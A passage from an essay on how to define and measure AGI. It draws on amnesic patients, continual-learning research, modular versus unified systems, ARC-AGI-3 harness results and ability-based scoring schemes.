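Children with early brain damage come closer to testing this. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* describes the work of Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues with three young people who had injured the hippocampus on both sides very early in life, two of them at birth. As adolescents or young adults, they had great difficulty remembering particular events, but they had reached normal levels of intelligence, literacy and general knowledge. They managed this without episodic memory, though they must have been storing facts and words, or they could not have learned to read. Nobody has found a person who developed normal intelligence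 with no lasting memory of any kind.

For a language model, training corresponds to those early years. Its weights hold what it learned then, and its context window lets it handle the present. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, a post on LessWrong, makes this comparison explicitly, describing two superhuman memories with no pathway between them. The comparison is inexact in two ways. H.M. could hold a three-figure number for several minutes only if nobody distracted him, while a context window can hold hundreds of pages. He could also still acquire some skills. When Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he strayed outside the lines about 30 times on the first attempt and hardly at all by the third day, although he had no memory of having tried it before. A model with fixed weights and no saved notes does not improve like this from one session to the next.

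Neuroscientists dispute how much H.M. learned without conscious knowledge. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that he received spoken instructions every time and used them, so his performance depended partly on facts he knew at that moment and then forgot. But he did improve between days, which required some lasting change that his conscious memory could not have supplied.

Whether the loss disqualifies someone depends on the definition. One based on reasoning ability would include H.M., while one like Nilsson's, based on doing most paid jobs, would exclude him. The same paper describes an even clearer example, D.C., a doctor with an IQ of 122 who had a similar operation. After six weeks in hospital, he believed he had arrived the night before, and he could not learn the hospital's name however often the examiner told him. Someone in that position can't practise medicine,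 even if he can solve a hard problem put in front of him.

### Whether workarounds for memory count

Hendrycks and colleagues object to counting methods that make a forgetful model behave as if it remembered. They call these methods "capability contortions", meaning the use of a strength to cover for a weakness. In one, developers load whole codebases or long histories into a large context window because the model can't store them permanently. In another, developers give the model a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues say this hides both that the model can't reliably retrieve facts already in its weights and that it has no store of its own experience that it can update.

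Hendrycks and colleagues distrust long contexts because they are inefficient, take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention mechanism, and don't scale to work that builds up over days or weeks. They also argue that contortions create a "brittle illusion of general capability", and that people who mistake them for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. They want integrated memory instead, which might be a small add-on set of weights that keeps adjusting to experience while the main model stays fixed.

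The reply is that only the result matters. Burnell and colleagues say that "short-term memory" and "long-term memory" are names for mechanisms in the human brain, which may not apply to AI systems. As with their other faculties, they would measure only how much a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately. The grocery-list question supports them, since its wording does not distinguish between an answer from the weights and an answer from a file. If the system gives the right list a month later, the user has what a good memory would have provided, much as a shopper who wrote the list down would.

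Longer tests would resolve much of this disagreement. If long contexts fail over weeks, a test that runs for weeks will expose the failure, and nobody needs to inspect the mechanism. If a workaround still succeeds after a year of varied use, calling it an "illusion" is much less convincing. Hendrycks and colleagues could still say that an AGI ought to hold its knowledge in an integrated form, but this would be a requirement about the system's parts, and their framework otherwise relies on tasks that anyone can set and grade.

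Burnell and colleagues accept one limit to the reply. If a tester wants to know what a system remembers about historical events and the system looks them up online, the test has measured its ability to search. This matters for diagnosis because a system that passes only by searching will fail when the information isn't online. The concern doesn't apply in the same way to a system's notes about its own past, because it can't find that information anywhere else.

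Evidence from 2026 supports the practical complaint. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), from October, reports that as a record of work grows, unmanaged context dilutes relevant information, slows responses and degrades attention. In an August survey, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) found that newer memory systems had substantially improved what agents retain and retrieve, but that memory "remains largely external to the model". They also report that models often revise their beliefs badly when new information contradicts old. This is a harder problem than storage, because a database can hold both an old address and a new one and return either.

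### Reasoning

Many problems that look hard are easy for somebody who has seen the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore look for "on-the-spot" reasoning, which they define as the deliberate and flexible control of attention to solve new problems that learned habits and scripts alone cannot solve. They test deduction, induction, planning, the attribution of beliefs to other people, and adaptation, in which the solver has to infer an unstated sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". Burnell and colleagues similarly say that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning.

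General intelligence needs reasoning because no store of solutions covers everything. But much everyday work repeats, and a system with enough recall could handle a great deal of it. The nearest human case is Kim Peek, an American savant who partly inspired the film *Rain Man*. He knew thousands of books by heart, but he had great difficulty with abstraction and depended on his father in daily life. His case suggests that enormous recall is a poor substitute for reasoning, although it can't isolate the effect of reasoning because his brain differed from most in several ways.

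Contamination makes testing difficult, and Hendrycks and colleagues would counter it by rewording questions or using similar but distinct ones. Open problems in mathematics mostly avoid this difficulty, because no solution exists for the model to recall. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted papers by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

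Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a statement from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and describes the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Specialists had worked on the problem for 35 years, so the models cannot have been repeating a known proof.

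The models surely combined known techniques, as human mathematicians do, but the definition excludes only problems that can be solved by learned methods alone. A better objection is that success at proofs, which have a definite goal and steps that can all be checked, doesn't show equal skill at tasks such as guessing what a colleague believes. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, noted that models which won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad still made elementary mistakes, as Observer reported in *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). In his view, AGI would also have to come up with the right questions and hypotheses, as great scientists do.

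The autumn's results came after those remarks, and they make it very hard to say that leading systems only recall. The remaining doubts concern consistency. Akinrele and colleagues report that models often change one belief without updating related ones, which leads to contradictions. Reasoning is therefore necessary, and the best systems have it at a superhuman level in at least one field, but how evenly they must have it is still an open question.

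### Learning

Learning and memory are closely linked, but Burnell and colleagues define learning as acquiring knowledge or skill and memory as keeping it. Under these definitions, a system that recalls old facts correctly but can't update them has failed at learning.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, made learning the core of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it started with and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. The central ratio of the formula, without its averages and weights, is:

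intelligence on a task ∝ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

- Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system's training already covers.
- Priors are the relevant information that the system had before it began to learn, for example rules that a programmer wrote in.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system received while learning.

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten million practice games and the other after reading the rules and playing twenty. If both started with the same prior knowledge, the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's ratio. A developer can give a program almost any particular skill with enough data or hand-written knowledge, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence.

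A system that already knows nearly everything it will need is a hard case for Chollet's definition. It might do excellent work and still score low, because his measure discounts skill that comes from extensive training. Anyone who defines AGI by results would consider that score irrelevant. But even this system would have to learn some things after training, such as a client's name or a decision made in last week's meeting, because they are not in any training text and general knowledge can't replace them. So almost any definition of AGI requires some learning after training.

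A model can learn in context or in its weights. In context, it follows a few worked examples or a set of instructions that a user puts in the prompt. This doesn't change its weights, so it loses the skill once that text is no longer in the context window. Further training changes the weights, so what the model learns that way lasts.

Changing the weights has a serious drawback. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, a network spreads its knowledge across the same weights, so training on something new overwrites what was there before. Researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models. Brains seem to avoid it because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and with little overlap, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes gradually. This is consistent with the case of H.M., who kept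 his old knowledge after losing much of his hippocampus.

Chollet's ratio does not reflect this difference. It measures the skill a system reaches on each task and how much it took to get there, with no deduction if the system then forgets. A model that masters a new puzzle from three examples in its context window can therefore score very well even if it retains nothing the next day. The ARC-AGI puzzles, including the interactive third version, accordingly test how fast a system learns, not how long it retains anything. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, say that robust behaviour requires systems to learn and retain new knowledge over time, and note that many current systems learn only in training or in context.

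### Continual learning, the gap that some call the last

Lasting improvement from experience goes by the name of continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark published in October, describes its aim as getting better over time while preserving useful earlier abilities. For an agent built on a language model, one step of the process can be written as follows:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

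Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for the notes and other state that the harness keeps between tasks, and e for the new experience. U is the procedure that turns these into an updated system. An agent learns continually if U improves its later work by changing the weights, the stored state or both. By this definition, a system could learn for years without changing its weights, as long as its notes improved its later work.

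Others define learning more strictly. Transformer describes it as a model updating its weights, and on that view a model with frozen weights does not learn, however good its notes are. Fan and Lan's scale falls in between, since its top grade requires experience to change how the system will act, but the change need not be in the weights.

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that nobody would solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed some months later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said it might be less difficult than it seemed, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. According to Transformer, the disagreement made people wonder whether Anthropic knew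 something others didn't.

Khoja and Hiscott made the most systematic case for singling out long-term storage. In October 2025 they sorted the gaps between GPT-5 and AGI, as *A Definition of AGI* defines it, by the size of the advance needed to close each one. Business as usual means steady research and engineering, a standard breakthrough is on the scale of the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in 2024, and a paradigm shift would reshape the field as pretrained Transformers, the networks behind current language models, once did. They expected business as usual to close the gaps in vision, hearing, speed, working memory and hallucination (confident false statements). They thought only long-term storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 had both scored zero, needed a standard breakthrough, and they put no gap in the paradigm-shift category.

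Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Since storage is worth 10%, a system that scored zero on it could reach at most 90%. The forecast therefore depends on the breakthrough happening, and on the other gaps being as routine as Khoja and Hiscott believed. Yann LeCun has argued that an intuitive grasp of the physical world may need more fundamental advances.

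Hassabis shared the diagnosis in early 2026. He described models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world", and told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026), Kantrowitz's account of the interview, reports that Hassabis expected AGI to need perhaps one or two more big breakthroughs. Candidates included continual learning, better memory, better planning and a more efficient context window that keeps only important information.

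Research later that year made progress on the problem but did not solve it. *Learning on the Job* (2026), from July, reported that agents with frozen weights can learn from feedback produced by their ordinary work. If this holds widely, a useful kind of continual learning is possible without solving catastrophic forgetting. In other experiments, the best method depended on what was changing. Reinforcement learning during use worked best when facts had changed, but misleading rewards easily disrupted it. An employee has to handle both changed price lists and vague customer complaints, so a method that handles only one would be insufficient.

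*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026) compares changes in context with changes in weights under a single procedure. Its findings suggest that further training on tasks with checkable answers can improve how an agent uses the experience it has kept. The two routes may therefore work best together, with details kept in stored notes and the skill of using them in the weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) starts from the premise that current agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments". It proposes a related design in which one loop updates the stored knowledge and a slower one revises the rules for managing it.

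That is not the satisfying solution that Douglas predicted for 2026. It fits Khoja and Hiscott's judgement that continual learning was the hardest of the gaps, but we can't tell from the year's work whether one breakthrough will be enough. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the field is further from AGI than most people suppose, but that continual learning is a smaller obstacle than they think. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives his view that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence, and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with a training method he and his colleagues developed. Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so he has a commercial interest in the claim as well as relevant expertise.

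### Necessary features and sufficient ones

Only some forms of the four features are strictly required. A general intelligence has to reason about unfamiliar problems, hold enough information in mind to do so, and learn at least within a task. It also needs a large body of knowledge, whether from childhood or training. No particular sense is necessary, and neither is memory for events. Whether it must also be capable of lasting learning after training is disputed. H.M. shows that general intelligence can exist without most of this ability, while D.C. shows that most jobs can't be done without it, so the answer depends on whether AGI is defined by general intelligence or by the ability to do most jobs.

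Having all four would still not be sufficient. A system could see, remember, reason and learn as well as a typical adult and still be unable to tell what it knew from what it was guessing. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts, where a good response is often to admit ignorance. Better recall would reduce the errors, but recognising uncertainty is a different ability, which Burnell and colleagues place under metacognition. Their ten faculties include others missing from the four, such as attention, social cognition and the executive functions that keep behaviour directed at a goal. Akinrele and colleagues also list goal-directed autonomy, self-monitoring and interaction with the environment among the main gaps in current AI.

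In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, E.V.R., who had lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a brain tumour. He still had all four features. He could see, hear and remember, and he scored well above average on intelligence tests. Yet he was unable to run his own life. He could not keep a job, made ruinous business decisions and might spend hours choosing a restaurant.

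An agent with the same fault might score very well on every test of multimodality, memory, reasoning and learning and then fail at a month of unsupervised work. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some tasks that most people can do. They present this as a hypothesis and say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

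## When a set of parts counts as one system

A definition of AGI that requires a combination of features has to specify what counts as combining them. Nobody doubted that the patient E.V.R.'s sight, memory, reasoning and learning belonged to one person, despite what he had lost, but it is less obvious when the abilities of software belong to one system. A company could put an image recogniser, a database, a puzzle solver and a trainable classifier into one app and truthfully claim that the product sees, remembers, reasons and learns.

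### A dispatcher with four specialists

A program could do nothing but route requests to four specialized parts. It would send pictures to a vision program, questions about earlier conversations to a database, logic problems to a solver, and requests to learn a new skill to a program that trains itself on examples. If each part does its own job as well as an average adult, a tester who checks the four features one at a time will find all of them.

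A user photographs a bus timetable and asks which bus will get her to the appointment she mentioned last week. The dispatcher can pick only one specialist. The vision program can read the timetable but has no record of the appointment, which is stored in the database. The solver could work out the answer if it were given the bus times and the appointment time.

A tester could catch this with a longer list of tests. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure how well a system integrates its senses for every combination of modalities, and they include two of their ten faculties, problem solving and social cognition, to test the others working together. But the number of combinations grows quickly, from 11 combinations of two or more for four features (2⁴ − 4 − 1) to 1,013 for ten faculties. The programmers could also write a rule for each combination as the testers thought of it, and the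 dispatcher would pass until somebody tried one that wasn't on the list. It would then fail because it has no way to combine its abilities when nobody has planned the combination.

A language model could replace the dispatcher and call the same specialists as tools. It gets the departure times from the vision program, queries the database for the appointment and compares them, even though nobody wrote a rule about buses and appointments. If the vision program returns an impossible time such as 27:40, the model can detect the error and call the program again. The specialists have not changed, so any unity the system has gained comes from the model that connects them.

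When the session ends, however, the model loses all of this unless it has a memory file that it writes to as it works and reads when it starts again. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a human version in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries, and he trusts what he reads there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook was part of his mind because he used it as other people use memory. By their standard, a memory file is part of the system if the model routinely consults and relies on it, but not if the model rarely opens it.

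The last step is to remove the outside parts and train one network to do everything. This seems the most unified design, and DeepMind had built a version of it by 2022.

### Gato, one network for 604 tasks

Gato used the same weights for all 604 tasks it was trained on. According to *A Generalist Agent*, its designers turned text, images, button presses and the torques of a robot arm's joints into tokens, put them in one sequence, and trained a transformer to predict the next token. Training scored only its predictions of text and recorded actions. In use, the context determined whether the next token was a word or a movement of the arm.

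At test time, though, Gato also needed a prompt containing an expert's run, according to *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* (2022), a survey of the field. The run indicated which skill to use, which is part of what the dispatcher did in the thought experiment.

*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that Gato did worse than specialist agents that had learned a single task by reinforcement learning, and about as well as the best existing system in robotics. Its context window was too short for it to learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples, so it needed further training. After that training it usually beat a network trained only on the new task, though not at the Atari game Boxing. Some of what Gato had learned from other tasks was therefore useful on new ones.

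The commenters who called Gato early or sub-human-level AGI were impressed by its breadth. Nando de Freitas, one of the DeepMind researchers behind it, went further on Twitter in May 2022, writing that the game was over and that reaching AGI was now about scale, meaning bigger and faster models with better memory, more modalities and new kinds of data. He was claiming that Gato was proto-AGI in the ancestor sense, which doesn't depend on how well it played. But his list included memory, where one set of weights had not been enough.

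### Four tests of unity

The simplest test is whether a system has **one set of weights**. Gato passes this test, but a model with tools does not. However, separate networks can pass by being relabelled as one. Four networks can be described as one larger network in which every connection between them is set to zero and a small switch turns on the right one. Formally this has a single set of weights, yet it behaves just like the dispatcher. The test also seems to count against designs like the human brain, which, as Burnell and colleagues note, has systems and modules with different but interconnected functions.

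A better test is whether the parts improve each other's work. Goertzel calls this cognitive synergy and made it a design principle of OpenCog. The theory assumes that a general intelligence needs different ways of creating knowledge for different kinds of memory, such as facts, skills and past events. Each of these methods tends to get stuck in a combinatorial explosion, where the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. For example, a search for a ten-step proof with ten possible moves at each step has ten billion sequences to consider. If a memory of similar proofs narrows the choice to two moves per step, 1,024 remain.

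Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, gives the idea a mathematical form, with a definition of "stuckness" and an inequality between the costs of different routes to a result. Roughly, two processes A and B have synergy when

cost(A → B) + cost(B's work) + cost(B → A) < cost(A carrying on alone)

The arrows stand for translating the problem into a form the other process can use and translating the result back. When translation takes a lot of time or computation, the parts work better separately, even if each is excellent. This is why Goertzel later wrote that cognitive processes should have access to each other's internal states. The specialists behind the dispatcher can't exchange anything, and a model that calls tools gets only what the tools return.

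Goertzel presents synergy as one possible principle for general intelligence on realistic computing resources, and hopes that the mathematics will lead to theorems about it. No one has yet proved that general intelligence requires it. Synergy is also awkward to test for, because its definition concerns a system's internal workings. A tester could remove one part and check whether the others get worse. H.M.'s brain surgery was a similar removal, and his IQ did not fall. By a strict version of the test, his reasoning and his ability to form new memories were hardly parts of one system.

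Another test is whether the system can **report on its own work across tasks**. If someone asks the dispatcher which of the day's jobs was the hardest, or whether the morning's chart affected the afternoon's plan, it can't answer, because no part of it handled both jobs. Metaculus uses a test of this kind to define "unified" in its question about weakly general AI. The test is easy to run, but a fluent report may be wrong. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient, P.S., whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain. They showed a chicken claw to the half that controlled his speech and a snow scene to the other half. His left hand picked out a picture of a shovel, to go with the snow. When they asked why, he immediately said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

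The remaining criterion is **transfer between tasks**, meaning that learning one task makes another easier. If a system needs 100 practice games to learn a card game from scratch but only 60 after learning a different one, transfer saved it 40 games. The dispatcher never shows transfer, because nothing one specialist learns reaches the others. Transfer can't be required between all tasks, since people often show little of it, and learning chess seems to help very little with anything else. But a tester can measure transfer without inspecting the system's internals, and adding a log or merging the weights does not fake it.

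| System | One set of weights | Parts help each other | Reports across tasks | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher with four specialists | No | No | No | No |
| Language model that calls tools | No | The model can call on the tools, but they can't call on it | Within a session | Within a session |
| Language model with a memory file | No | Yes, if the model consults the file | As far as its notes go | As far as its notes go |
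| Gato | Yes | No separate parts to compare | Very little, given its short window | Sometimes, after further training |

The memory file does better than Gato on two of the tests, though only Gato has a single network. So a single network should not be the condition for unity.

### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published results for GPT-6 Astra run with two different harnesses on the same private set of tasks. The best scores with each harness were 37 points apart, which bears on whether a harness counts as part of the system.

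The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark as 135 small games, 25 public and 110 private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and on each turn can press one of a few keys or click a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that a player needs only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, so each game partly tests transfer. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished every level.

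The score depends on the number of moves. Thinking is free, and so are any tool calls that don't affect the game. For each level that the system finishes:

level score = (h / a)²

The score for each level depends on how many moves the system made compared with the median person. A system that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Beating the person earns a small bonus, but no game can score above 100%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all the games.

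The claim that people solve 100% of the games means only that at least one person solved each game, and the median human baseline covers only people who finished the level. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The baseline was even harder to match before 14 April 2026, when the median replaced the second-best person, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

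In spring 2026 the leading models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and found that the models often identified what a key did without working out the rule behind it, and that they mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Frogger. Opus finished the first level of one game while acting as if its click teleported a character. It kept doing so in the next level, which required pushing, and never recovered.

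Part of these models' apparent inability to carry a lesson from one level to the next came from the test harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping messages (a setting called compaction), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

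Astra's runs came that September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the Standard harness as letting a model choose notes to carry forward throughout a game. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's "opaque reasoning state" between requests and compacts longer conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. Some press accounts are less exact. Business Standard, for example, wrote that the standard test erases the model's memory after every move, which overlooks the notes.

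| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rough cost, Standard | Rough cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. When the setting is the same, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. More reasoning also made the runs cheaper, because Astra needed fewer moves. With the adapter, effort had almost no effect on the score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. At that setting there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from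 having a good record of the game.

ARC Prize also reported that Astra made fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it made 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. This comparison must be for Astra with the adapter, because a run that did so well would score far above 62.7% under the scoring rule.

Even the lower score is far above the 0.43% of a few months earlier, and Astra got it without the adapter. Some of the improvement may be specific to this kind of game, because developers had known the format for months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised this possibility about Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% earlier in the summer but improved much less on a different, private set of puzzle games. ARC Prize does not regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

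### Is the harness part of the system?

Someone who defines AGI by a threshold on this benchmark, say 90%, would have to place Astra both above and below it. They could resolve the contradiction by counting only the model and treating everything else as help, or by applying the threshold to the whole assembly.

Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system. They expect isolating the core model to become less practical, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work inside and the components may not be separable. They also expect testing the model alone to become less informative, because people use it with instructions and tools, and such a test doesn't show how the combination will perform.

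In its launch paper, ARC Prize promised official scores without any harness, on the grounds that a future AGI should not need outside help designed for a particular task. But it admitted that a model might be using tools behind its API, where ARC Prize can't see them. It also expected good ideas to move from the harness into the model, as had already happened with chain-of-thought prompting. Users first prompted models to write out their steps, and OpenAI later built the idea into o1. If only the model counts, moving a mechanism from outside the API to behind it could turn a system into an AGI without changing what the system does.

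Burnell and colleagues concede that their approach has a serious drawback, because it makes the intelligence attributed to a model depend on the harness around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. It is hard to tell how much of that result is due to Opus and how much to Nvidia's engineers.

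The calculator comparison fits some harnesses much better than others. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human solutions. It works like a small version of Block's lookup machine, and all of its intelligence belongs to the people who played. Other harnesses contain strategies that people designed after seeing particular games. One from a team at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this overfitting and aims to exclude it, because the resulting score measures how much human intelligence went into the harness.

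Unlike a calculator, which does something the person can't do, the adapter mostly gives Astra back its own earlier work. As far as ARC Prize's description goes, it contains no advice about the games. It also did almost equally well across private games that OpenAI's engineers were not supposed to have seen. OpenAI says it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. A person playing in the Standard harness would be rather like H.M. with a notebook, able to read what they had written down but not to remember why.

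Burnell and colleagues ask that human participants get the same tools as the AI systems, so that the comparison is fair. ARC Prize's human testers had no outside tools, but they did remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. In that respect, the adapter run is closer to the human condition than the standard run. One reason for caution is that ARC Prize can't read the preserved state, so outsiders have to trust that it contains only what the model produced.

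The Standard harness remains the better way to compare models because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and says that the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". Mixing the two is misleading. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. *Reasoning Is More Than the Model*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, uses a testing system called AlphaDiana to vary the model and the harness separately while keeping budgets and scoring the same.

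A definition by combination can allow a system made of more than one network, but it should apply to a named model in a named harness, which the developers fix before the tests and don't change between tasks. Otherwise a company could report memory, reasoning and learning scores for the same weights from three different harnesses, and no system that anybody could use would achieve all three.

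## Turning a list of abilities into a score

After choosing a model and a harness, an evaluator still has to decide which abilities to measure and what to do with the results. Testing ten abilities produces ten scores, and an evaluator who wants to call the system AGI, or most of the way there, has to turn them into one verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues add up points to get a percentage. Burnell and colleagues compare a system with a sample of people on each ability and deliberately give no total.

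### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human cognitive abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The evidence for it is mostly correlations among the scores of thousands of people on many tests. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, and somewhat less reliably on a test of mental rotation. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that could explain these correlations. A century of this work has produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and many narrow ones, such as associative memory and spatial scanning, at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow CHC theory, explicitly or not.

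The definition divides the ten points for each ability among narrower tasks.

| Ability | Where the ten points come from | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture (2 each) | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Reading, writing, English usage (3 each), letters (1) | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus (2 each) | 4 | 10 |
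| On-the-spot reasoning | Induction (4), deduction, theory of mind (2 each), planning, adaptation (1 each) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Images (4), text, sound, combinations of these (2 each) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations (4), gist of stories and events (3), exact recall (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency (6), avoiding hallucination (4) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception (4), generating images (3), visual reasoning (2), scanning (1) | 0 | 4 |
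| Auditory processing | Speech recognition (4), voice (3), phonetics, rhythm, musical judgement (1 each) | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten tests (1 each), from reading a passage to moving a mouse pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues published task descriptions, with examples, that anyone can grade by hand, rather than a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The example for planning is a 14-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. The only direct flights connect London with the other two cities, and the traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The stays add up to 16 days because each of the two travel days counts for both cities, and the only order that works is Reykjavik, London, Bucharest. GPT-5 earned the point for planning and GPT-4 did not.

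Graders can use the best benchmarks available at the time, but a good benchmark score is normally necessary for a point and not enough to earn it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to reach different totals, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement was reasonable. This flexibility keeps the definition usable as benchmarks become outdated, but it also means that a total such as 57 is less precise than it looks.

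Both models are now old. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and a year after GPT-5 came out, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores for only those two. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. GPT-5 has 150 points on it, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has about 162. The group's newsletter gave Fable 5.2 a record 174 in November. Index points can't be converted into scores on the ten abilities, but the increase makes it very unlikely that a current model would still score 57.

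Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, wrote *Do we already have AGI?* when GPT-5.4 was current. He expected GPT-5.4 in an agent harness to score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but highly doubted that it would reach 100%. Some of that gain on memory would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call a contortion. Todd also guessed that a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to benchmark.

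The gap in induction has narrowed since then. GPT-5 earned only two of the four points for induction, and Hendrycks and colleagues listed the ARC-AGI puzzles as an unsolved challenge in abstract reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private version of ARC-AGI-2 in December 2026, where the previous year's winner had scored 24%. The teams built their entries for these puzzles, so the results don't add points to any general model's score.

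### Jagged profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues call a row like GPT-5's "jagged", with full marks in mathematics and a zero in storage. They find that models are strong where training data is plentiful, as in knowledge, writing and mathematics, and weak in what they call foundational cognitive machinery. Todd described the same unevenness in the models of early 2026, which were at expert level on coding tasks lasting several hours but worse than almost all humans at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or at running a vending machine while somebody tried to scam them. Agents have improved since, so these examples may be out of date even if the unevenness remains.

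People have uneven profiles too, but rarely with a gap as wide as H.M.'s.

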